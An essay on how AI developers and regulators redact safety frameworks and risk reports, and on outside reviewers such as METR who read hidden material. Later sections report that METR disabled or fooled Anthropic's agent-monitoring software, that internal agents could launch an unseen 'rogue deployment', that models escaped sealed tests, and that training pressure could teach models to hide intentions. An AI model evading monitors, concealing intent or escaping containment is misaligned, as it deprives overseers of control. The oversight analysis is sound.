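Export officials publish their limits and keep most of their reasoning private. AI developers write their own thresholds, and until 2026 American law let them decide how much to publish. California now requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Both states let developers redact their frameworks to protect public safety or trade secrets.

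A company can therefore keep a commercial secret without pretending that disclosing it would be dangerous. Critics suspect that some companies falsely cite safety anyway, because it sounds like a better reason for secrecy than competitive advantage.

### What California lets a developer redact

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places most of its duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it defines and assesses its capability thresholds. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. The law counts harm as catastrophic if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

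A developer may redact these documents when "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with another law. It must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. A note such as "two sentences on a laboratory method, removed for public safety" might be enough. The developer must keep the unredacted text for five years.

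The redaction clause doesn't require the developer to show the redacted text to anyone. Only the state's attorney general can sue over a violation, and the maximum penalty is $1 million, less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face it. An unnecessary redaction might count as a failure to publish a compliant document, but the attorney general would first need a reason to suspect that the hidden text was harmless. That reason would most likely come from an employee. The law protects staff who work on the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a violation, though a late amendment removed this protection for contractors.

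The public learns less about models that a company uses internally. It can read how the developer assesses the catastrophic risk from them, but not what the developer found. The developer sends a summary of its findings to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. Only officials with a specific need to know may read the summary, and nobody can obtain it through a public records request. From 2027 the Office must give the legislature an anonymised report on safety incidents each year, but it doesn't have to include anything from these summaries.

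### Omissions that need no explanation

The duty to explain applies only when a developer redacts something. OpenAI, for example, left its cut-offs out of its governance framework, so it has nothing to redact there and does not have to explain their absence.

An earlier version of the bill would have made this harder. It required companies to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail", according to the legislative text in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Legislators struck out those words. The final law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" its thresholds, which a few general paragraphs could probably satisfy. It also requires companies to publish "summaries" of risk assessments, which leaves them plenty of room to omit details.

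Counting redactions is therefore a poor way to measure secrecy. A company that publishes a detailed report with ten lines blacked out may look more secretive than one that publishes two vague pages. The law also doesn't require any official to count redactions.

Scored reviews give a better idea of how much the frameworks leave out. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from AI practice and from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, which can leave its limits unclear even when nothing is redacted.

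The reviewers based their scores on written commitments and did not check whether companies kept them. They accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. But vague wording, like a redaction, prevents readers from working out what a company will do.

### What New York gave up

An early version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, the New York State Senate's *A. 6453*, let the attorney general see a company's unredacted safety protocol on request. When the governor signed the Act in December 2025, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) described a similar right for the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. It also described a yearly independent audit with a published summary.

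Neither survived in the final version, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026, nine months before the law was due to take effect, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) replaced the original text and copied California's redaction clause almost word for word. It also dropped employee and customer privacy, which A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists among the original grounds for redaction. To redact information for privacy under the amended Act, a company would need another law that required it to protect that information.

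New York's law still goes further than California's in two respects. A framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles its thresholds, so a company that leaves out its cut-offs may find that harder to defend. The Act also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider further publication requirements. The office could use this power to make companies list their redactions in one place, with a reason for each, or to ask for the unredacted frameworks.

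### A regulator that sees the full report

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI show their regulator much more than they have to show the public. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a company writes a report on the risks of each of its most advanced models. It must give the unredacted report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can take up to 15 more business days to deliver the full report, as long as it provides an interim one. The Office can also ask for a detailed description of the model's architecture and the company's tests, and the company must keep that description for at least ten years.

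The public gets a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. The company may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would make its safeguards less effective. The publication rule doesn't require it to mark what it removed or say why. European readers may therefore learn less about a removal than Californian readers do, even though the regulator in Brussels knows far more than the one in Sacramento.

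The Code lets developers withhold information from the AI Office only when national security laws require it. If the US government classified the result of a National Security Agency test, an American developer might have to leave it out of its report to the AI Office as well.

| | California | New York, as amended | EU Code | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for removal | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | Sensitive commercial information, effectiveness of safeguards | Legal duties, intellectual property, public safety, privacy, and possibly others |
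| What the reader learns | The character of the redaction and the reason, as far as possible | The same | No duty to mark or explain removals | That each redaction exists, and usually a brief reason |
| Who sees the full text | Nobody automatically | Nobody automatically, unless the new office requires it | The AI Office | At least 200 employees, and outside reviewers in some cases |
| How long the company keeps it | Five years | Five years | At least ten years for supporting documents | No set period |

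### What the federal bills could change

Congress is considering three bills that would give a federal regulator a position similar to the AI Office's. The first, the FRONTIER Act, was introduced in July 2026 and would require model cards, risk frameworks and independent audits under uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its sponsors want to avoid rules that vary by state.

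By December the FRONTIER Act had changed, and there were two stronger bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require the regulator's approval before a company could release an advanced model, while the draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. None of them would override stronger state laws, so California and New York could probably keep their redaction rules.

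An official who has to approve a model, or who works inside the company that built it, has good reason to read what the company redacted, but the public might still learn very little. The White House already reviews unreleased models and has refused to publish even the rules for doing so. A federal law could require the regulator to say, for each public safety document, whether it has read the full version and whether it accepts the redactions.

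### The companies' own grounds

California allows redactions only on the grounds it lists, while section 3.5 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists four grounds but allows others. Anthropic's intellectual property ground also extends beyond trade secrets to "other confidential business information". However, Anthropic promises to keep redactions to a minimum.

The policy separates commercial reasons from safety reasons, so Anthropic could easily label each redaction with its reason, but it hasn't promised to do so. A one-word label would reveal almost nothing to an attacker and would show readers how much of the hidden text was removed for safety. California's law may require something like this for the documents it covers, but it isn't clear that the law covers every risk report, because Anthropic handles some of its legal duties in separate documents.

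Other developers promise less. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to redact or summarise its test results and safeguards where necessary, for example to protect intellectual property or safety. A summary doesn't mark what was left out, so readers may not know to ask about it. In its risk framework published that year, xAI gave public safety, national security and intellectual property as grounds for redaction, and said it might show unredacted versions to qualified outside testers or government agencies.

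### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

Companies have combined the two kinds of reason since well before these laws. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs, and withheld the full version because it feared people would use it for spam, impersonation and fake news. It published the model's size and design, but kept back the training data and code and the weights of the largest version.

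OpenAI then released larger versions in stages over nine months. In August, two graduate students at Brown University released their own copy of the full-sized model, built mostly from public information. OpenAI released the original in November and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Many researchers had accused the company of exaggerating the danger to get attention. In hindsight the fear was too strong for that model, but OpenAI's choice of what to withhold fitted its stated reason, because it kept back the weights, which a spammer needed, while giving rivals most of what they needed to build their own model.

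OpenAI offered GPT-4 to paying customers from its release in March 2023, with safeguards, but withheld the information a rival would want. The GPT-4 technical report gave no details of the model's size or architecture, the hardware and computing power used to train it, the training data or the training method. OpenAI attributed this to "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of models like GPT-4.

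Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, was unusually candid about the two reasons in an interview with The Verge the next day. He said competition was the more important one at the time, and that he expected safety to matter more as models became more powerful. The report had given the reasons side by side, so its readers could not have known that competition mattered more.

### Is safety a cover for commercial secrecy?

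Companies' motives for withholding information are hard to prove, and much of what critics cite concerns a lack of transparency rather than motive. In a letter to Senate leaders in September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups complained that AI companies had "not been fully transparent" about losing control of unreleased models. They wanted mandatory, independent audits. In the letter, the groups didn't identify what the companies had hidden or accuse them of giving a false reason for hiding it.

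A month later, Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic read as if the company's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns. If he is right, that is a reason to be wary of Anthropic's safety claims in general, but his argument isn't about redactions.

The history of California's law provides more direct evidence. An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to publish their risk assessments of models they use internally. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the removal of this requirement among changes made "to address opposition concerns". The bill's opponents included the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, both of which represent technology companies. Yet the law justifies keeping these assessments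 secret by finding that they might contain information that could threaten public safety.

Both accounts may be accurate. California's constitution requires legislators to give a reason whenever they limit public access to official records, so they needed one whatever had prompted the change. Some assessments probably would contain dangerous details. That would justify redacting those details, as the law allows for publicly released models, but it doesn't explain why the public can't see any part of the assessments.

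University researchers use the Foundation Model Transparency Index to score how much developers disclose. The average score fell to about 40 out of 100 in the 2025 edition, from 58 the year before. The comparison is rough because the researchers changed the questions and added companies. Developers disclosed the least about training data, computing power, and how people used their models after release.

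Most of this information would be of little use to attackers but more useful to rivals and to publishers suing developers over copyright. The pattern therefore fits commercial and legal caution better than fear of misuse. It is evidence that safety is a pretext only if the companies claim to be withholding the information for safety, which they often don't. IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose far more, although IBM has less to lose because its models compete less directly with the most advanced ones.

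### The developers' reply

Developers can fairly answer that a detail may be both commercially valuable and dangerous. A cheaper way to train a powerful model is worth a great deal to a competitor, but it would also help a hostile government or a company that wouldn't add safeguards, and a developer who publishes it can't control who uses it.

The EU Code lends this some support. It asks companies to tell the AI Office about new architectures that make models much more efficient, and about techniques that make it easier to spread training over many sites. The Code treats this as information about how risks are changing, because such advances can give more people access to dangerous abilities. The same advances would also be among a company's most valuable trade secrets.

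Secrecy might also slow a race between developers. OpenAI warned when it released GPT-4 that competition could lower safety standards, and a company that publishes its methods helps its rivals catch up. But this argument is hard to test and would justify hiding almost anything useful. It also suits the leading company, which would want to keep its methods secret even without safety concerns.

An honest explanation of a redaction can reveal the secret. A note that reads "removed because it names the easiest step to automate" would show an attacker what to look for. California's law allows for this by requiring an explanation only as far as the reason for secrecy permits. But a developer can nearly always name its legal ground for a redaction without describing the hidden text.

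Even when safety and commercial secrecy are both lawful reasons for a redaction, it matters which one a company gives, because they lead to different decisions. Regulators can ask a company to give up some commercial advantage when the public needs the information, but publishing a dangerous method could hurt the people they want to protect. A safety reason also implies that other developers should withhold the same detail, so if a company would be happy for its rivals to publish theirs, safety probably isn't the reason.

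### Testing a doubtful claim

Outsiders can test a company's claim that it withheld text for safety reasons, even if they can't see the text. The GPT-4 report is a useful case because OpenAI said it was leaving out details, named the categories, and cited both safety and competition as reasons. It omitted the details rather than blacking them out, but the effect was the same.

**Does the developer give a reason for each item?** OpenAI explained everything it withheld in one sentence. The training data and the hardware raise different concerns. Separate reasons would have shown whether safety applied to every item or only one, and might have shown whether OpenAI had other reasons it didn't mention. Legal risk could have been one, as publishers and authors have since sued the company over its training data.

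Whether a withheld detail would help an attacker or only a rival depends on what the attacker can already do. Someone who wants to trick GPT-4 into helping with a crime gains almost nothing from knowing how many processors OpenAI used to train it. Someone with the money and skill to train a comparable model could save time by knowing the training method. In 2023, a few large companies and perhaps some governments had that money and skill. Safety was therefore some reason to withhold the method, much less reason to withhold the model's size, and hardly any reason to withhold the hardware.

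**Do competitors publish it?** Meta described the size of its LLaMA models, their training data and the amount of computing used to train them a month before OpenAI withheld those details about GPT-4. The LLaMA models were weaker than GPT-4, so OpenAI could call the comparison unfair. That became harder to argue after DeepSeek published similar information about V3, though not the full contents of its training data.

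This test can mislead if the competitor was reckless, since one company's mistake doesn't make a disclosure safe. It works better for features of a safety policy. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. If a developer says it can't publish something that another developer already publishes, it has to explain why its case is different.

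OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, when several companies already offered stronger models, but it still does not appear to have published the details it withheld in 2023. Any danger in publishing them must have shrunk a great deal since then, and so must their commercial value.

American law doesn't help much with this test. In California and New York, developers must keep the full text for only five years, after which they may delete it without ever having published it. Public records law has a similar weakness. Reinvent Albany's *Memo of Support* (2026) objects that businesses in New York can get a blanket, indefinite exemption for records they submit to a state agency, and supports a bill that would make them reapply periodically. Developers could similarly review each redaction whenever they publish a new report, and restore the text if the original reason no longer applies.

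OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it planned to give more technical details to outsiders who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. None of these advisers seem to have published their conclusions. Anthropic now asks its outside reviewers to comment publicly on whether its redactions are reasonable, which is a much stronger check if the reviewers are free to disagree.

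On this evidence, safety was a weak reason for most of what OpenAI left out, but a plausible one for withholding the training method. OpenAI may still have been entitled to keep all of this secret, since no American law required it to publish the details. Even now, California's law wouldn't make it disclose a model's size or training data in a safety framework. But OpenAI could have called the hardware and the model's size commercial secrets, and cited safety only for the training method.

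## Reviewers who see what the public cannot

OpenAI could have settled some of the doubts about its GPT-4 report by letting an outsider read the missing details and say publicly whether they were left out for safety reasons. This outsider would be a trusted intermediary, a person or body that sees hidden material on the public's behalf and reports a judgment without revealing the material.

In the biscuit example, a reviewer could read all 50 test questions and confirm, without helping an imitator, that the 12 permanently withheld ones contain parts of the recipe, that the two published samples are typical, and that the model answered 34 correctly.

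How far the public can rely on a reviewer depends on the terms of the review. A reviewer who hopes for more work from whoever appointed them has a reason to be lenient. The reviewer may see the whole file and question staff freely, or may see only a summary. A confidentiality agreement limits what the reviewer can write, and the company or agency usually checks the text for secrets before publication. This check is reasonable if the company or agency can remove only secrets, but much less so if it can block publication altogether. The terms should also cover what happens if the reviewer objects, because a company that doesn't have to respond can publish the criticism and carry on as before.

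### When Anthropic has to invite a reviewer

Anthropic sets its terms for private reviewers in section 3.6 of version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026. Reviewers receive the full risk report, except for anything Anthropic can't legally share or must withhold to preserve its legal rights. It can't withhold a passage from them just because it is sensitive or might leak. Anthropic may split a report among several reviewers, but each section has to go to at least one reviewer. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days on the evidence, the reasoning, any disagreements, and ways to reduce risk.

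Reviewers also assess the redactions, without disclosing the hidden text. They describe in general terms what and how much Anthropic removed, say whether they accept its stated reasons, and judge whether it has fairly balanced its own interests against the public's. They also say whether any hidden text is material to their disagreements with the report. That last answer may be the most useful, because readers can use it to judge whether they can follow the dispute from the public version.

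A full external review is compulsory only if a report meets two conditions:

- It covers a "highly capable" model, which is one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research, either because it could replace the company's researchers or because AI progress is doubling in speed.
- It is "significantly redacted". This means that the redactions omit information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important in evaluating the overall risk, so that someone with only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with the conclusions.

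Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, chief executive, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate body that elects most of the board) decides whether a report meets the second condition. The 200 or more employees who receive the unredacted version can object if they think the public version is inadequate.

A model that crossed Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons would not trigger a compulsory review, no matter how much of the report was redacted. This gap is strange, because some of the best reasons for redaction apply to biology, and outsiders can check little of it themselves. Anthropic might reply that automated research could speed up every other danger. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the trust the power to request a review of any report, but that review can be private.

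Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is an example of this gap. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. On that account the first condition was not met, so even heavy redaction would not have made a review mandatory. The trust had not asked for a review either. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) wrote that if he were the trust, he would at least ask for one next time.

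Anthropic did ask one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, to review a draft, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The 24-minute review, which Anthropic published, criticized the company for redacting an entire incident, among the most informative about the model's alignment, when it could have published a more abstract account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and deserves some credit for publishing them, but a model it trained is not an independent reviewer, and the review opens by acknowledging that conflict of interest.

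### What METR saw and said

METR, the evaluation group that counted the companies' safety policies, has done most of the published outside reviews. Its access and its freedom to publish have varied.

| Review | What METR saw | What it said about redactions | Control over METR's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage by its models, October 2025 | The full report, an internal review, and answers to a checklist | Justified on balance; a few were material | Anthropic checked for secrets and changed nothing |
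| Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | The full report, and answers to more than two dozen questions | Five, all broadly reasonable; part of one could be public | Anthropic could redact or veto; METR reworded one point |
| Anthropic's section on automated research, May 2026 | A private supplement, including survey questions | None marked for comment | Anthropic could redact or veto; no redactions |
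| Frontier Risk Report on four developers, May 2026 | The companies' most capable internal models, and facts about how they used them | Some context left out without a mark at each place | The companies' approval was not required |

For the pilot, Anthropic (2025) gave METR all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found that the redactions covered topics such as how the company trains its models and filters training data. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction in the text, so readers could be sure that nothing else was missing.

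METR's questions had more effect than its verdict on the redactions. It asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to hide bad intentions. Anthropic first answered that any pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Someone with only the public version could not have prompted that correction.

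METR was less able to check what it was told. It wanted to compare Anthropic's answers with those of employees who hadn't seen them, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. One of the redactions it considered material was an estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into the newer model. METR thought the redaction appropriate but couldn't directly verify the estimate, so here it relied partly on Anthropic's word, as the public did.

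METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is more specific about redactions. Anthropic had attributed four of the five redactions to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR pointed out that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property, and that the safety redaction also protected the company's own security. These corrections are small, but an outsider couldn't have made them, and they show that a reviewer can check a company's reasons for redacting text without revealing the text. METR (2026) published its reviews of both the original and the revised report, so readers can see which objections led Anthropic to make changes.

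METR's most critical review concerned whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. Anthropic based its case mainly on a survey of 16 employees and reported that none believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows that the evidence looked much weaker from inside. The lowest answer employees could choose on the key question was a chance below 50%, so all 16 could have chosen it while believing the chance was 49%. Five employees had at first chosen a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. One never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

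METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly for reasons outside the report. By then the public had used the model for months without any credible account of it automating a dangerous field of science. METR helpfully kept its judgment of the risk separate from its judgment of the report. If it had only announced that it agreed with Anthropic, readers would probably have assumed that the company's evidence was good.

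The reviews also had two gaps. METR judged Anthropic's redactions, but not its decisions to leave other information out of the report. The section on automated research had no marked redactions for METR to assess, though its argument relied heavily on private evidence. As under California's law, a company can avoid scrutiny by omitting material instead of redacting it.

METR also did not review the two sections on chemical and biological weapons in that report, published in February. In August, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months its filters against biological weapons had not run on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors gave feedback on its models. The February report had not considered those platforms as a source of risk. A biologist who read only the report would probably have missed the problem, because the report contained nothing about the platforms to question. A reviewer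 who could inspect systems and talk to staff would have had a better chance of finding it.

METR had already tried working that way. For the Frontier Risk Report, one of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that watches the company's AI agents, and managed to disable or fool it with modest effort. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" that ran without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

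### Terms for a reviewer inside the company

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes terms for that access. Evaluators would see whatever the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers can see. They could ask for more, and the company would have to agree or give a specific reason for refusing. Before publication, the company could correct factual errors and redact a narrow range of sensitive information. The evaluators would control the rest of the text and say whether any redaction was material to their conclusions.

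These terms would clearly improve on those for METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI last summer, which let the company redact any private information beyond an agreed description of the work, though the investigators did explain how significant the redactions were. The proposed right to redact may still be too wide. Charnock and colleagues compare it to one suggested by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which covers commercially sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. A serious safety failure is usually both commercially sensitive and unfavourable, so somebody other than the company should settle disputes about whether it can be redacted.

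Charnock and colleagues want a named senior employee to be responsible for responding when evaluators object to something they find. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, then to a government agency if the company still didn't deal with them. They acknowledge that developers may be less willing to volunteer for a review that could end with a report to the government.

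Anthropic has already agreed to some similar terms for one investigation. After several of its models reached the open internet during tests meant to be sealed off, it gave METR an initial eight weeks to investigate. METR can read records from before and after the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, requires large developers to hire a third party each year to independently audit whether they comply with the law's section on safety frameworks. New York dropped a similar requirement before its law took effect. The audit can catch a company that ignores its legal duties, but the auditor doesn't have to assess whether the threshold is any good, so a company could pass with one that is far too high.

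### Judges who read the file

Governments have used intermediaries for much longer than AI companies have. In the simplest arrangement, a judge reads the secret document alone and decides whether the government can keep it secret. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1973 that judges couldn't do this with classified records under FOIA, the public records law. Congress changed the law the following year to allow it, over President Ford's veto.

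Judges may now read such records, but they don't have to, and they often rely on a sworn statement from the agency instead. *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) shows the danger of taking the agency's word. Three widows sued after their husbands died in the crash of a military plane that was testing secret equipment. The Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its accident report, which no judge had read. When the report became public decades later, it contained evidence of poor maintenance but no technical details of the equipment. A later court refused to find fraud by the government, because officials might have thought even minor details were sensitive. Still, a judge who had read the report could have asked whether the families might see part of it.

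Having a judge read the documents is especially practical in the lawsuit over the White House's AI framework, because the 60 withheld pages would take only an afternoon. Deciding whether the NSA had put its cyber threshold in the right place would be much harder, because few judges have the technical knowledge.

In *An Outcomes Analysis of Scope of Review Standards* (2002), the legal scholar Paul Verkuil found that federal trial courts overturned agencies in only about 10% of FOIA cases in the 1990s. He had reason to expect a higher figure, because judges are required to decide these cases afresh. The rate may be low partly because agencies can release documents when they expect to lose. Even so, someone who sued to see a hidden threshold would probably lose.

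A company may have a better claim than the public to see the government's evidence. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, to give up wind farm projects near a Navy training area in Oregon. A federal appeals court ruled in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) that the government had to show Ralls the unclassified evidence behind the decision, but not the classified evidence, and give it a chance to reply.

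An AI developer whose model the government restricted could cite *Ralls* to ask for the unclassified part of its file. It would first have to show that it had lost constitutionally protected property, which might be difficult if it had joined a voluntary review. Even if it won, only the developer would see the evidence.

### Lawyers with security clearance

A judge who hears only the government's side may not notice what is wrong with it. Britain has dealt with this since 1997 by using special advocates, who are lawyers with security clearance. When the government relies on secret evidence, for example in a deportation on national security grounds, the person affected and their own lawyers leave the room. The special advocate stays to challenge the evidence and argue that more of it should be disclosed.

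The main weakness is that special advocates who have read the secret file generally can't discuss the case with the person they are protecting without the court's permission. They may know that a witness claims to have seen him in a certain city, but can't ask him where he was. In 2009 the House of Lords ruled that people under strict anti-terrorism orders had to be told enough about the allegations to give their special advocate useful instructions. Two years later, most of Britain's special advocates signed a statement calling these closed procedures inherently unfair. Their view deserves a good deal of weight because they had worked inside the system and had no obvious reason to criticize their own work.

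Canada adopted special advocates in 2008, after its Supreme Court struck down a system that left the judge to test the secret evidence alone. The new system made a difference in the case of Adil Charkaoui, whom the government wanted to deport as a suspected terrorist. In 2009 the judge ordered the government to disclose more of its evidence. The government withdrew that evidence instead and conceded that the rest was not enough, so the case collapsed.

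Craig Forcese and Lorne Waldman compared several such systems in *Seeking Justice in an Unfair Process* (2007). They preferred an older Canadian arrangement in which lawyers for a review committee could keep questioning the person after reading the secret file, as long as they revealed nothing secret. AI reviewers need the same freedom. For example, a reviewer who finds a strange result in a hidden biology test should be able to ask a carefully worded question of a specialist who hasn't seen it.

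The American court that approves surveillance for intelligence purposes also hears mostly from the government. Since 2015 it has kept a panel of outside advisers with security clearances, and it normally appoints one when a case raises a new or significant legal question. In 2018 advisers argued that the FBI was breaking a rule about recording its searches for Americans' communications. The court agreed, and so did the court above it.

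The advisers can't help in cases they are never sent. The court approved four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, without appointing anyone to argue the other side. The Justice Department's inspector general, who could read the FBI's own files, later found 17 significant errors or omissions in those applications. An adviser might also have missed them, because many involved facts that the FBI had left out.

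A cleared advocate could argue for the public, instead of for one accused person, when an AI threshold is classified. The advocate might ask why officials chose one cut-off over a stricter one, or why a definition had to be secret. Nuclear safety campaigners in California sought something similar when they asked for a closed hearing, but the court held that they had no right to one. Congress would probably have to create the advocate's role.

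### Legislators and their auditors

Members of Congress are the only people in this group whom voters elect. The House and Senate intelligence committees can see classified programmes and threaten their budgets, which gives them far more leverage than an outside reviewer has.

Congressional intelligence committees seem to make limited use of their access to secrets. The political scientist Amy Zegart argued in *Eyes on Spies* (2011) that the committees lack expertise and real control over spending, mainly because intelligence oversight wins few votes. Industries and local interests press other committees to pay attention. AI developers might apply some of that pressure, but mostly for looser thresholds.

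A legislator who finds a problem may be unable to explain it publicly. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate committee, warned that the government had secretly reinterpreted a surveillance law. He couldn't reveal that the government was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans, so voters couldn't tell whether he was right to object, as Sagar would have expected. Most people learned what Wyden had meant only when Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013.

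The committee's investigation of CIA torture had a better outcome. Its staff reviewed about six million pages of records and wrote a report of more than 6,700 pages. In 2014 the committee published a summary of about 500 pages, after months of argument with the CIA and the White House over redactions. So a determined committee can uncover and publish a great deal. But the agency under investigation greatly influenced what the public could read, and the full report is still classified.

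Congress has no guaranteed role in overseeing the AI threshold. Tech Policy Press notes that Executive Order 14409 requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to GAO, the congressional watchdog. A committee could still ask GAO for an audit, as Congress did with the nuclear plant standard. However, intelligence agencies have often resisted GAO's auditors.

### Research centres for the classified test

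In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu proposed another intermediary for the order. She wants federally funded research centres to do the testing, as an outside check on the NSA, which both helps to set the threshold and applies it. Universities or non-profits run these centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, mainly for the government. The centres already employ people with clearances, and several have worked on both AI and cybersecurity.

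The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) sets out the proposal in five steps:

1. The agencies named in the order write the classified tests and set the threshold.
2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Defense Department assigns it to a research centre.
3. The centre tests the model in a secure environment and keeps full records.
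4. It sends the department a classified report, which says for each standard whether the model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it, or can't be placed.
5. The NSA's director reads the report and makes the final decision.

Liu suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. She bases the division of labour on the government's system for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors test a product and officials decide whether to accept the risk.

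The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so AI developers can't win them over with money. This is an advantage over a company that sells evaluations. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would pay the centres, so they would have some reason to avoid embarrassing it.

The proposal would also improve accuracy more than accountability. A centre might notice that officials had scored a model wrongly or had treated two similar models differently, but it would take the threshold as given and would not have to say whether it was sensible. The director could also overrule the centre without the public finding out. The government could fix much of this by asking the centres for a second report on the tests and the threshold, and by publishing how often the director had departed from their findings. Neither that number nor the centres' verdict would tell an attacker anything about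 the tests.

### Who chooses the reviewer, and who pays

Good experimental evidence shows that these arrangements matter. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran a trial with 473 plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). For some of the plants, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the legal limit, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

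An AI risk report is much harder to check than a chimney. A good reviewer may also care more about its reputation than about the next contract. METR, which relies on donors, told Anthropic that its evidence was inadequate. But Anthropic still selects its own reviewers, subject to the trust's approval. Its policy bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company, such as a team that depends "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. A firm that earned half its income from them might still qualify. The quoted part of the Illinois law doesn't prevent a developer from choosing a lenient auditor either. A regulator could avoid much of this conflict of interest by assigning reviewers and charging developers a fee.

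Confidentiality agreements cause a different problem, because readers can't see what a reviewer decided not to write. Anthropic had the right to veto two of METR's reviews but didn't use it, and METR says it wants future agreements to allow only redactions. Anthropic's current policy promises that reviewers may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how the company treated them. That is a better rule if the contracts match it. A reviewer could also announce each review when it begins, as METR was allowed to do for its 2026 reviews, so people would notice if the result never appeared.

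Qualified reviewers are also scarce. METR has said it lacks expertise in biological weapons and cybersecurity, the two fields most published thresholds cover. People who can judge a hidden test in either field have often worked for a developer or an intelligence agency, or hope to. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave almost no reviewers, so the best companies can do for now is probably to disclose the ties and use more than one reviewer. If two reviewers read the same file separately, the public could also compare their conclusions.

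Even if a reviewer is expert, independent and well paid, the public has to trust the reviewer instead of the company. This is often better, since METR has less to gain than Anthropic from calling a model safe and loses credibility if it turns out to be wrong. But it doesn't help a reader who trusts neither of them.

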